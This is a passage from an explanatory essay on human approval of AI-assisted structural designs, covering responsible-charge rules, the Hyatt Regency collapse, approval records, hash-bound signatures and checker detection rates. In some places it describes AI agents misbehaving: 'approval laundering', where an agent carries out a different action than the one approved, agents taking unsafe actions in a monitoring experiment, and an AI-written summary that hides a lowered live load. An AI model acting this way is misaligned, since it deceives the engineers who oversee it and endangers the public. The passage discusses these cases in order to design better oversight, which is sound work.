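- *The report.* Using AI was partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent and had verified the text. But Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had not included the necessary technical citations.
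- *The plans.* Using an AI drafting tool was not unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents.
- *Disclosure.* Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though the board favoured openness where AI plays a substantial part.

The board accepted that Engineer A knew the subject, so the case concerns a competent engineer who reviewed the work too briefly. After the mentor retired, nobody else reviewed Engineer A's work before it reached the client, and the client ended up doing the check. Most clients could not do that for a structure. They may notice dimensions that don't line up, but not that a load case has disappeared from the analysis.

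The opinion leaves some uncertainty about how much involvement is enough. The board treated a thorough review of the AI's draft as sufficient direction and control for the report, but for the plans it quoted the stricter definition, under which review after preparation is not enough. The board's older decisions also differ on this point. NSPE's *BER Case 20-02* recounts that the board was once strict about engineers sealing plans they had not prepared, then relaxed its position in Case 90-6 to avoid imposing an impossible standard. Under the relaxed position, an engineer could ethically seal such plans after checking them. NSPE's current definition also requires involvement in the design.

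### When an agent delivers a finished design

This definition is hard to meet when an AI agent receives a brief in the evening and returns a complete frame by morning. If the engineer only wrote the brief and reviewed the frame, that isn't enough under NSPE's definition, even if the review was careful.

The board in Case 24-2 compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the intern, questions the recommendations and accepts a solution only after understanding it. By that comparison, the engineer makes the main decisions by choosing the structural system, fixing the loads and supports, setting a utilisation ceiling and picking between the alternatives, while the agent supplies the sizes. If the engineer asks only for "a six-storey office with as little steel as possible", the agent makes those decisions too.

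States differ on what an engineer must do before sealing a design. Alabama's rule, *Ala. Admin. Code r. 330-X-2-.01*, requires the licensed engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. A Utah statute, in the copy published by CounselStack, is more permissive and lets an engineer seal some work after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. The same finished design from an agent might therefore be easier to seal lawfully in Utah than in Alabama, depending on how it was produced.

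The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require the engineer to be able to reproduce the output independently of any AI program. An engineer can do this for a single beam with a few lines of arithmetic, but could not repeat by hand an optimiser's search through thousands of frames. A workable reading is that the engineer must be able to reproduce the calculation that shows the chosen frame is adequate. The guidelines also call for the engineer to direct the work throughout its development, so a calculation at the end would not be enough by itself.

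The GKN Aerospace trial shows why some engineers will find this rule formalistic, since the output was the same whether the engineer delegated the whole task or directed each step. Only the step-by-step approach would clearly meet NSPE's definition, which does not govern Swedish aerospace work. The best defence of the rule is that the trial's output was correct, so the trial did not test how each approach handles an AI error. If the AI makes a wrong assumption early, an engineer who directs each step has a chance to see it before a hundred members depend on it, and can later explain why the design took the form it did.

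A firm can build that involvement into the software, for example by requiring the agent to stop for a decision after it proposes the structural system, before it relies on any assumption missing from the stored baseline, and before it reduces a margin. The profession has not settled whether this is enough. The description of NSPE's 14 October 2026 web event, *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, mentions a working group that is still studying how agentic AI affects engineers' duties.

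### Law and guidance

Most published positions on AI in engineering are guidance. The binding rules are state laws and board regulations on responsible charge. Many of these rules predate current AI tools but still apply to them. North Carolina forbids engineers to seal a document unless they were in responsible charge of the work. Raybon (2025), executive director of Florida's engineering board, explains in *Regulation in the AI Era* that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work in that state.

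North Carolina changed its rules on responsible charge in May 2024. Until then, engineers in the state could exercise it only over employees, according to North Carolina Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. Tying control to employment makes little sense for a software agent.

Some boards have explained how they apply existing rules to AI, as in the North Carolina guidelines and the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). The Texas board treats AI as a tool, considers its existing rules adequate and tells engineers to review the output for completeness and accuracy. It also warns them not to use AI for work in which they lack established competence.

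The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) is a letter that passes on NCEES's 2025 position statement. NCEES wants engineers to independently check AI output before using it and to document methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho board told its engineers that the statement was not part of Idaho law or rule. NCEES's model law also has no legal force until a state adopts it. One 2026 motion would define a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document".

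The professional associations take much the same view:

- NCSEA, the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations, advised in July 2025 that AI does not change an engineer's legal responsibilities. It compares an AI error to a mistake by an intern or junior engineer, and expects lawsuits over unsafe AI-assisted designs.
- ASCE (2024) adopted a policy that AI cannot replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer.
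- NCARB, the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards, wants any regulation of AI to keep the licensed architect in responsible control and accountable for everything under the seal, as reported in Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.
- ICOR, a council of four organisations that includes NCARB and NCEES, has issued principles for regulators across the design professions.

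The Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a November article on architectural practice, points out that the publications from NCARB, ICOR and NSPE have different legal effects and do not create one binding national method of verification for architects. These bodies agree that the licensed professional remains responsible, but they largely don't specify how much checking is enough to meet that responsibility. A firm has to specify this in its own procedure, which its insurer may ask to see.

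### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but these requirements probably don't cover most structural design software. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

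These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk through a list of uses or through product laws. The listed uses include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply. A tool that designs a bridge doesn't manage or operate the traffic on it, though a system that monitors the bridge in service and closes a lane might qualify. The product laws include those for lifts, but software that designs a lift is not a component of the lift. They do not include the general law on construction products.

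On the natural reading, a program that sizes beams therefore falls outside the class. Its errors could kill people, which seems to meet one part of the Act's definition of a safety component, but the program would also have to be a component of something the Act covers, and a finished building does not contain the program that designed it. A firm outside the class can still use Article 14 as a checklist. The article requires that the overseer be able to reverse the output and stop the system, which matches the power to refuse in the approval chain.

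### What a signature is for

Requiring a signature can improve safety by involving a competent person, giving that person a reason to be careful, making the decision traceable, and giving someone the power to stop the change.

A licence shows that the signer has passed examinations and has relevant experience, but not that they are good at finding errors in AI output, which is a different skill from designing.

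*Deterrence.* An engineer who may lose a licence has reason to review carefully. But licensing boards may deter less than this suggests, since few engineers who skimp on one review can expect the board to find out. According to Raybon's newsletter, in the year to June 2025 Florida renewed about 41,600 engineering licences, processed 192 complaints and recorded 17 final orders, two suspensions and no revocations. Fines and costs came to about $124,000, or roughly $7,300 per order. The low numbers may partly reflect good conduct, and engineers also fear lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and damage to their reputation.

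A named signer makes the decision traceable, because that person can later explain why the firm accepted a lower margin. This matters most when many people each see only part of a change, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. If one person signs last and must accept the whole change, that person has a reason to ask for any information they lack.

The strongest justification for requiring an engineer's signature is that the engineer can refuse to sign, which can prevent a failure instead of only punishing someone afterwards. NSPE's guide states that, within the scope of the sealed work, an engineer's authority over public safety overrides the employer's. That authority does little good if the engineer expects to be fired for using it. A firm should therefore decide in advance who can overrule a refusal, and should exclude the project manager responsible for the deadline.

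### When the signer has little control

The best-known criticism of such arrangements is Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The paper's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automated systems had shaped what the operators could see and do.

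An engineer who seals AI-assisted designs can be in the same position. For example, a manager might buy the AI tool, a vendor might train it, and one engineer might receive 40 finished designs on a Thursday with a request to seal them by Friday evening. If a floor later fails, the engineer's name is on the design. Cortis and colleagues hold that engineers are personally responsible for sign-off and cannot delegate that responsibility to a tool. This protects the public from an engineer who blames the software, but it doesn't give the engineer more time or a better view of the inputs.

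Defenders of the seal can fairly reply that a licensed engineer, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, can decline to sign, and that the design cannot harm the public while it is still on paper. An engineer who seals 40 designs without time to check them has done something wrong. But Elish's criticism still applies to the manager who set the deadline and to the vendor, neither of whom signs anything. If the engineer takes all the blame, the manager and the vendor have less reason to change the conditions that made the error likely.

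A signature is defensible only if the signer has real control. Before making someone a signer, a firm should be able to show that the person can see the baseline and the inputs, has hours set aside for the work, can change the AI's brief, and can refuse without a penalty. If any of these is missing, the firm should supply it or delay the change. The manager who decides how many changes each signer handles should also sign for that decision, so the record shows who set the workload.

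### The software maker's liability

The maker of the AI tool usually signs nothing and accepts little liability. SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), by an engineer and a lawyer, explains that AI cannot take professional responsibility because it is not a person. The engineer of record's firm remains liable for errors in the sealed documents, and software licences disclaim liability for the output.

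In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) argues that the outcome in an American court could depend on how the engineer worked. Naser imagines two projects with identical steel connections. In the first, the engineer supplies hand calculations, sets conservative bounds, states where the AI model is valid and explains every departure from its recommendations. A court would then probably ask whether the engineer had been negligent, and the vendor's liability would stay within the licence terms. In the second, the engineer copies the connections from a vendor's web portal after a few spot checks. The design then looks more like a product the engineer merely stamped, so an injured party could argue for strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence, and the vendor might become a co-defendant.

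If Naser is right, the vendor has the most legal protection when the engineer checks most carefully. The vendor then has the least legal reason to correct an error in the tool, even though it can correct that error in every copy. Naser's argument rests on thought experiments rather than decided cases, so a court might disagree.

European law is moving some liability towards software makers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract. A vendor's disclaimer may therefore bind the engineering firm that accepted it but not a resident injured by a falling floor. The resident would still have to show that the software was defective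 and that the defect caused the injury. The vendor would surely answer that its tool only proposed the beam and that a licensed engineer accepted it.

NSPE would also hold people who design, develop or deploy AI systems that directly affect public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. That would make someone at the vendor responsible too. Until a law requires this, a firm can ask for part of it by contract, for instance by requiring the vendor to name an engineer who is responsible for the tool's structural calculations and reports known errors to every customer.

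## What the approver must see, and what the signature covers

A signature protects people only if the signer knows what the change does to the structure. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into the lobby and killed 114 people. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the drawings that contained the critical change, but apparently none of them had calculated its effect.

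### One rod becomes two

The second- and fourth-floor walkways hung one above the other on steel rods from the roof. The rods passed through hollow cross-beams, each made of two steel channels welded together, and each beam rested on a nut and washer on the rod. In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from that beam to the second-floor beam.

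Let P be the design load that one walkway puts on one rod, which was 90 kN. The forces are then:

| Part | One continuous rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Nut under the second-floor beam | P | P |
| Rod between the two floors | P | P |
| Nut under the fourth-floor beam | P | 2P |
| Rod from the fourth floor to the roof | 2P | 2P |

With one rod, the second-floor walkway hangs directly from the rod, so the nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only the fourth-floor walkway. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so that nut has to hold up both walkways.

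The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives the official figures. The bureau, which later became NIST, built and tested copies of the connection between beam and rod.

| Fourth-floor connection | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Capacity expected under the building code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
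| Capacity estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Share of the expected capacity | 60% | 27% |
| Safety factor (the code implied at least 1.67) | 1.01 | 0.46 |

The report's abstract also compares the load on the evening of the collapse with the expected capacity of 302 kN, giving a figure of 31%.

The connection as originally designed was too weak to meet the code, but the National Bureau of Standards concluded that it would have held on the evening of the collapse, under a load of at most about 51 kN. As built, the most heavily loaded connection carried about 95 kN, of which 84 kN was the weight of the walkways. *Hyatt Failure from the Perspective of a Forensic Engineer* calculates that the connection as built would have deformed badly and permanently even with nobody on the walkways.

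Comparing the new design with the old one would have revealed the doubled load, but not that the old connection failed the code. A reviewer therefore needs both the comparison and a check against the code limit.

### What the stamps covered

*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), the appeal court's opinion on the engineers' licences, describes in detail how the change got through. The fabricator had trouble making the original detail and proposed the two rods to the project engineer, who approved them and assured the architect that they were sound. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) adds that the engineering firm asked for a formal change request and put off its final review until the request arrived, but the fabricator never sent one.

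The two rods then appeared in the shop drawings, which show the fabricator's workers how to cut and drill the steel. A technician at the engineering firm checked the sizes and materials and asked the project engineer about the change. The engineer answered that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". That was true of the forces in the rods, but the force on the upper nut had doubled.

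The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of connections like this one, but nobody made it. The court thought it reasonable to infer that the project engineer had not done the necessary calculations, and federal investigators could not obtain the originals. The project engineer testified that the fabricator was supposed to design the connection, while the fabricator assumed that the engineer already had. The final drawings left out load figures that had appeared in preliminary sketches. Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, points out that either party could have designed the connection, but neither did because responsibility was unclear.

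The engineers had one more chance to find the error when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid them to check the design of the whole atrium. They reported that the walkways were satisfactory, although they had checked only the roof steel.

Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of the project engineer and the engineer of record, and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations in 1988. One finding against the engineer of record was that he had sealed a structural drawing without reviewing it or making sure anyone else had. The court also held that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had not collapsed, because the breach of duty was complete once the unsafe design they had approved went into the building.

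### The approval record

An approval record shows who approved what, on what evidence, and which exact version they saw. For a change that reduces a safety margin, the record needs eight entries, and the Hyatt case provides a reason for each.

1. *The exact change.* A reviewer should not have to spot a second rod among hundreds of other details. Missouri's transport department has a rule of this kind for special precast concrete designs. Under MoDOT's *106.16 Special Designs and Shop Drawings*, the producer has to point out what makes the design non-standard.
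2. *The margin before and after, under the baseline's loads and assumptions.* An engineer who read "force on the fourth-floor nut: 90 kN before, 181 kN after" could hardly have called the two designs basically the same.
3. *The total change since the original baseline.* The Hyatt's hanger rods lost half their strength in two steps. Bernhardt calculates that the rods first planned, 1¾ inches thick, had an allowable load of 182 kN, just above the 181 kN required. Thinner rods of stronger steel would have had 155 kN. The rods actually installed were thin and made of ordinary steel, and had 93 kN. They did not cause the collapse, but they also broke the code.
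4. *The affected members and connections, including those that nobody edited.* The dangerous increase was in a nut and a beam that looked much the same in both designs.
5. *The source of each input, and the person responsible for it.* This entry would have shown that nobody had taken responsibility for designing the connection.
6. *The verifier's output, including a list of what it did not check.*
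7. *The alternatives.* The fabricator had a practical reason for wanting two rods, and the engineers could have accepted them and strengthened the beam where it rested on the nut.
8. *The reason for the reduction.* The signer needs to know what the project gains in exchange for the lost strength.

### The record for the altered beam

Take again the case in which the client has confirmed the lower load, the baseline now uses it, and only the firm's own cap blocks the AI's smaller section. The record for lifting that cap might look like this:

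| Entry | Altered beam |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Plastic modulus from 1,000,000 to 850,000 mm³; no other member edited |
| Utilisation, current baseline (12 kN/m) | 0.80 before, 0.95 after |
| Total change, original baseline (15 kN/m) | 0.93 before, 1.09 after; the beam could no longer carry the original load |
| Affected members and connections | Connections at both ends, because the new section has a thinner web (the upright part of the beam) |
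| Sources of inputs | Live load: client's letter, accepted by the engineer of record. Dead load, span and supports: structural drawings. Steel strength: project specification. Factors: current US load and steel standards |
| Verifier output | Bending 0.95; end connections below 1.00; sag under live load 20 mm, limit 22 mm; floor vibration not checked |
| Alternatives | Keep the present section: 0.80. Use 950,000 mm³: 0.85 now, and 0.98 at the original load |
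| Reason | Saves about 50 kg of steel per beam |
| Limit to lift | The firm's cap on the total rise in utilisation, for this beam only |

The sag and the steel saving are illustrative figures for beams of about this size. The sag limit is the span divided by 360, a common limit.

A signer who saw only "utilisation 0.95, passes" would probably accept the beam. But the full record shows that nobody has checked vibration, so the signer should ask for that calculation first. It also lists a 950,000 mm³ beam as an alternative, which many engineers would choose because it saves some steel and could still carry the original 15 kN/m if a later tenant needed it.

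The record should also offer two ways to refuse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. One of their recommendations is that software distinguish refusing a single action from refusing the whole approach. An engineer who rejects 850,000 mm³ may want a slightly bigger beam, or may want the AI to leave this beam alone because heavy machinery will stand on it. If the software doesn't record which, the AI may propose 860,000 mm³ for a beam the engineer wanted it to leave alone.

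### Tying a signature to one version

An engineer who signs on Monday for a beam of 950,000 mm³ has not agreed to the 900,000 mm³ beam that the AI substitutes on Tuesday. To enforce this, software can use a hash, a short code that a fixed formula computes from the contents of a file. If someone changes a single digit in the file, the formula gives a different code. The procedure has three steps:

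1. The review program freezes a package that contains the design data, the baseline, the verifier's output and version number, and the approval record.
2. It computes a hash of the package, and each person in the approval chain electronically signs that hash.
3. Before releasing the design, it computes the hash again. If the two codes differ, the program blocks the release, the signatures lapse, and the change goes back to the first signer.

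The package should include the baseline because an engineer who accepts 0.95 at 12 kN/m has accepted both numbers. If the signature covered only the beam, someone could later raise the load without invalidating the approval.

AI agents in other fields have the same problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a November 2026 paper on approval screens, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues make it a design principle that the software binds an approval to the exact action and checks again if any detail changes. They cite Wang's work on "approval laundering", in which an agent's software carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

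Saving a drawing again without any real change may alter the file's hash and cancel everyone's signature. A firm can mostly avoid this by hashing an exported list of members, connections, loads and supports instead of the drawing. It should not go further and exempt "minor" structural edits, since the second rod at the Hyatt probably looked like a minor fabrication detail.

A hash of the design file would not have caught the change at the Hyatt. The original drawings still showed one continuous rod, so their hash would have matched. The change was in the fabricator's shop drawings, which the workers followed. Shop drawings therefore need their own approval record, which should include the hash of the approved design, and someone has to compare the shop drawings with that design connection by connection.

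A hash proves which version of a file someone signed, but an engineer's legal responsibility may extend beyond that version. Under the Missouri law in the Hyatt case, an engineer who sealed any document for a project was responsible for the whole engineering project, unless they attached a signed and sealed statement that listed the documents covered and disclaimed the rest. The engineer of record had not attached one. The court also rejected the defence that engineers customarily left connections to the fabricator.

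An engineer's signature on one change should not count as permission for later ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If an engineer has approved ten small reductions to a safety factor, the software should still require approval for the eleventh.

### An experiment with four approval screens

The best direct evidence on what to show an approver comes from an experiment on office tasks. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless by themselves but complete something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user asks an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so an approver can recognise the problem only if they know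 what went into the file. The three-round reduction of the example beam has the same structure, since each round looks acceptable compared with the one before.

The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total. The fourth screen was the team's own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact action, linked it to the relevant earlier steps, and stated the combined effect in plain words. It contained the same facts as the third screen and gave no verdict.

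| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | Also the exact file, recipient and settings | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier step, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
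| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last, a drop that chance alone would be unlikely to produce even with only 20 people per screen. Most of that drop came from adding facts. The effect of organising them is much less certain. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the ledger had 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may help a good deal or not at all. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger did no better than the log, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 on each screen.

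The result carries over to engineers only in part. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and they typically decided in about half a minute. They had to match an action to a rule, whereas an engineer has to judge whether a beam has strength to spare, and can calculate the answer. An engineer's licence may also depend on the decision. These differences suggest that engineers would do better than the volunteers. But half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while an engineer may go weeks without seeing an unsafe one and so miss it more easily. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how engineers would perform in a design office. The ranking of the screens is more likely to hold, because even a skilled approver cannot find a problem in facts that are missing from the screen.

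The number of legitimate requests refused also depends on how common unsafe ones are. If 50 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, then at the rates in the experiment, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would stop about 15 more unsafe requests and refuse about 55 more legitimate ones. That is a good trade for a structure, because wrongly refusing a beam uses some extra steel and an hour of someone's time. But it will annoy the people whose designs are returned, so the record should make it easy for them to answer the objection and resubmit.

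Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The researchers also tested the monitoring software behind the ledger without a human approver. When that software could block actions, one AI agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. This supports having software decide whatever it can, such as whether a utilisation is above 1.00, before a person sees the proposal.

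In a further test relevant to the record's third entry, the full monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 without its stored history of earlier steps. A verifier that compares each revision only with the last accepted one has a similar weakness.

### Who writes the summary

If more facts help, it is tempting to have the AI explain its proposal as well. The trouble is that a fluent explanation directs the reader's attention, and the AI that wants a change accepted would be choosing what to mention. For the altered beam, before the client confirms anything, it might write:

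*The beam has been resized for efficiency. Utilisation is 0.95, within the code limit, and steel use falls.*

Every word is accurate, but the summary omits that the AI lowered the live load. The verifier's version would be less pleasant to read:

*Utilisation at the stored live load of 15 kN/m: 0.93 before, 1.09 after. The proposal changes the live load to 12 kN/m. No source attached.*

This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. The project engineer's answer had the same fault, since it was correct about the two rods but left out the nut.

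A clear explanation may also make a reader more confident than the evidence warrants. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but increased their false confidence. They also cite research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI unless the explanations made the answer easier to verify. Their own ledger takes its facts from a separate recorder and never from the agent's account of what it did.

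Every figure in the approval record should come from the verifier or the stored baseline. The AI may give the reason for the change and suggest alternatives, both labelled as AI-written. The verifier should calculate the utilisation of each alternative.

Signers should be allowed to read the AI's explanation, because it may include reasons for choosing a section that the verifier lacks. They should read it after the figures, so that they can compare the two.

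The verifier's summary can mislead too. A page of passed checks looks complete even if nobody programmed the verifier to consider vibration. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary from their own system could make people trust it too much, and they propose testing how many reviewers notice deliberately wrong summaries. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest course is to print "not checked" in the same type size as "passed", and to link each figure to its calculation so that a signer can open it.

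## How many design errors human checkers find

Engineers miss some errors even with a complete record in front of them. A check's detection rate is the share of a design's errors that it finds. This rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because a firm can count only the errors its checkers found.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. In a survey in Australia in the 1980s, the engineers M. G. Stewart and R. E. Melchers asked practising structural engineers to check wind load calculations for a low-rise frame that contained several deliberate errors. They compared how well the participants detected each error with the error's size, its effect on the design and the time spent checking.

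The percentage error in an input can differ a lot from the percentage error it causes in the bending moment. If the example beam's real dead load is 12 kN/m and the designer enters 10, the load is 17% too low but the factored moment is only 6% too low. When the designer enters the 11 m span as 8 m, as in the earlier case, the span is 27% too short and the moment is 47% too low. Neither input looks odd on the page, but a checker who compares the resulting beam with those in similar floors is much more likely to notice the span error.

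The survey results suggested that existing models of checking were too simple. In a simple model, a checker might find half of the remaining errors in each hour, which gives 50% after one hour, 75% after two and 88% after three. That may be reasonable for slips in arithmetic, but if a load case is missing from the calculations, a third hour of rereading them may be no more use than the first.

Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, modelled three kinds of check. In self-checking, designers review their own work. In independent detailed checking, another engineer works through the calculations. In overview checking, an engineer judges whether the design as a whole looks right. The data on self-checking came from engineering students who reassessed their own exam answers, and the data on the other two came from surveys of practising engineers.

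The proposed models cover the effects of error size, time and experience, but *Checking Models in Structural Design* describes the survey data as limited and the results as preliminary. Students rereading exam answers also work under different conditions from engineers, who have deadlines and can lose their licences. Engineers who receive calculations from a researcher may suspect errors and check more carefully than usual. Percentages from such studies are therefore a weak basis for predicting how well one firm's checkers will do on its own designs, and the firm has to measure that itself.

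Records of failures can't show what share of design errors checkers find either. Matousek and Schneider published a large study of structural safety at ETH Zurich in 1976, and *Errors in Structural Engineering* cites a 1977 paper by Matousek that reports on a survey of 800 construction failures. Such a survey is useful for learning what goes wrong, but any design error in it had already escaped whatever checks there were. If checkers caught 90 out of 100 dangerous errors, the other 10 could end up in the survey. The survey would look the same if there had been only 10 errors and the checkers had caught none.

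### What simulated checks achieve

Stewart and Melchers also simulated the design of a rafter, the sloping roof beam in the kind of steel portal frame used for warehouses. Checks were most effective at improving reliability when they caught between 60% and 90% of errors. Two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures caused by human error.

Two checks that each catch 60% of errors together miss 16%, and two that each catch 90% miss 1%. Failures can nearly disappear even though errors remain, because some errors make a member too big and others use up only part of the margin. The range of 60% to 90% is the share of errors each simulated check had to catch, and it does not show that real checkers catch that many.

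*Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014), a study from Delft University of Technology, simulates the design of a concrete beam in an office building. It divides the work into small tasks, such as looking up a requirement or calculating a formula, and gives each task a probability of error. In the model, a routine calculation goes wrong about once in 40,000 times, while determining a value in an unfamiliar problem goes wrong 3 times in 100.

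One output was the amount of steel in the top of the beam. Without any check, 78% of the simulated designs were free of error. This rose to 85% when designers checked their own work and to 89% when a superior also checked it. The self-check corrected about a third of the faulty designs, and the superior corrected about a quarter of the rest.

These are low detection rates, yet the superior's check greatly reduced the calculated probability of failure:

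| Designer and checks | Failures per 10,000, beam in a frame | Failures per 10,000, single beam |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, self-check only | 11 | 52 |
| Experienced, with a superior's check | 3 | 10 |
| Inexperienced, self-check only | 13 | 54 |
| Inexperienced, with a superior's check | 4 | 11 |

The superior's check cut failures by about 70% to 80% because it removed nearly all the errors that left far too little steel in the beam. The remaining errors were mostly less dangerous. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes, and the errors that matter for an approval chain are those that make the structure unsafe.

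The designer's experience made much less difference than having a second person. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the simple task and expect different results for more complicated designs.

The simulated check is also very basic. The program repeats a step if the result falls outside the range that the designer or superior would find realistic, and after two repeats it carries on with the wrong value. This check catches results that look wrong, but it would pass the altered beam, whose utilisation of 0.95 looks ordinary. de Haan and colleagues call their error probabilities quite subjective and say the results are useful only for comparing one design process with another.

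In later work at Delft, Ren and colleagues used structured expert judgement to estimate how much working conditions affect the chance of error. The method uses calibration questions to test how good each expert's estimates are. The estimates are then used in a simulation that includes a checking step and calculates the reliability of a simple floor slab. This method collects opinions more carefully, but it still does not count the errors that real checkers miss.

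### How many unsafe changes get through

If the detection rates are known, or assumed, the number of unsafe changes that survive an approval chain follows from a short formula:

Surviving unsafe changes = unsafe changes proposed × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

Each *d* is the detection rate of one check. Suppose 5 of 100 changes proposed by an AI are unsafe, and two people check them in turn, each finding 70% of the unsafe changes that remain. The first check leaves 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 unsafe changes, and the second leaves 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. A third check at the same rate would leave about 0.14.

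The ASCE 7 target of 30 failures per million a year adds up to about 0.15% over 50 years. If 0.45 unsafe changes survive checking for every 100 proposed, and one in three of those eventually causes a member to fail, they alone would add as much risk per change as the code allows for a member. At the same rate, 1,000 proposals would leave 4.5 unsafe changes. These estimates assume that people check an AI's work as well as they check a colleague's, which may not be true.

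The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the second checker is as likely to find an error that the first one missed as any other error. This assumption can easily fail if the second checker sees the first signature. Suppose the second checker then makes a separate calculation for only half of the changes and accepts the rest on trust. The second checker's detection rate falls from 70% to 35%, and about 0.98 unsafe changes survive. If the second checker accepts everything on trust, 1.5 survive, the same as with one checker, even though the record shows two signatures.

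Two checkers who never speak to each other can also miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half of the unsafe changes are easy to spot and each checker finds 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker finds 45%. Each checker still finds 70% overall. But the changes the first checker misses are mostly hard ones, so the second finds less than 70% of them. Out of five unsafe changes, an average of 0.76 get past both checkers, compared with 0.45 if all the changes were equally hard to spot.

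A second checker who uses a different method can catch more errors than the basic formula predicts. If the errors that are hard for the first checker are easy for the second, and vice versa, only 14% of errors get past both checkers.

| Second check, after a first check at 70% | Unsafe changes that survive, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Accepts the first signature every time | 1.50 |
| Accepts the first signature half of the time | 0.98 |
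| Separate calculation, same errors hard for both | 0.76 |
| Fully independent | 0.45 |
| Different method, opposite errors hard | 0.14 |

The figures are illustrative, but the second checker has the same average skill in every row that involves a separate calculation. The results in those rows differ because the checks miss different errors. This is why a hand calculation can be a better second check than another run of the same computer model.

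In hospitals, two nurses often check a drug before a patient receives it. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, who found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer medication errors or less harm than single checking. This does not prove that the second check is useless. Human Reliability considers it critical that checks be independent rather than "primed", which means that the first person gives the second information that can bias the result. Telling a structural checker that the utilisation "should come out at about 0.95" is an example of priming.

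### The Florida International University bridge

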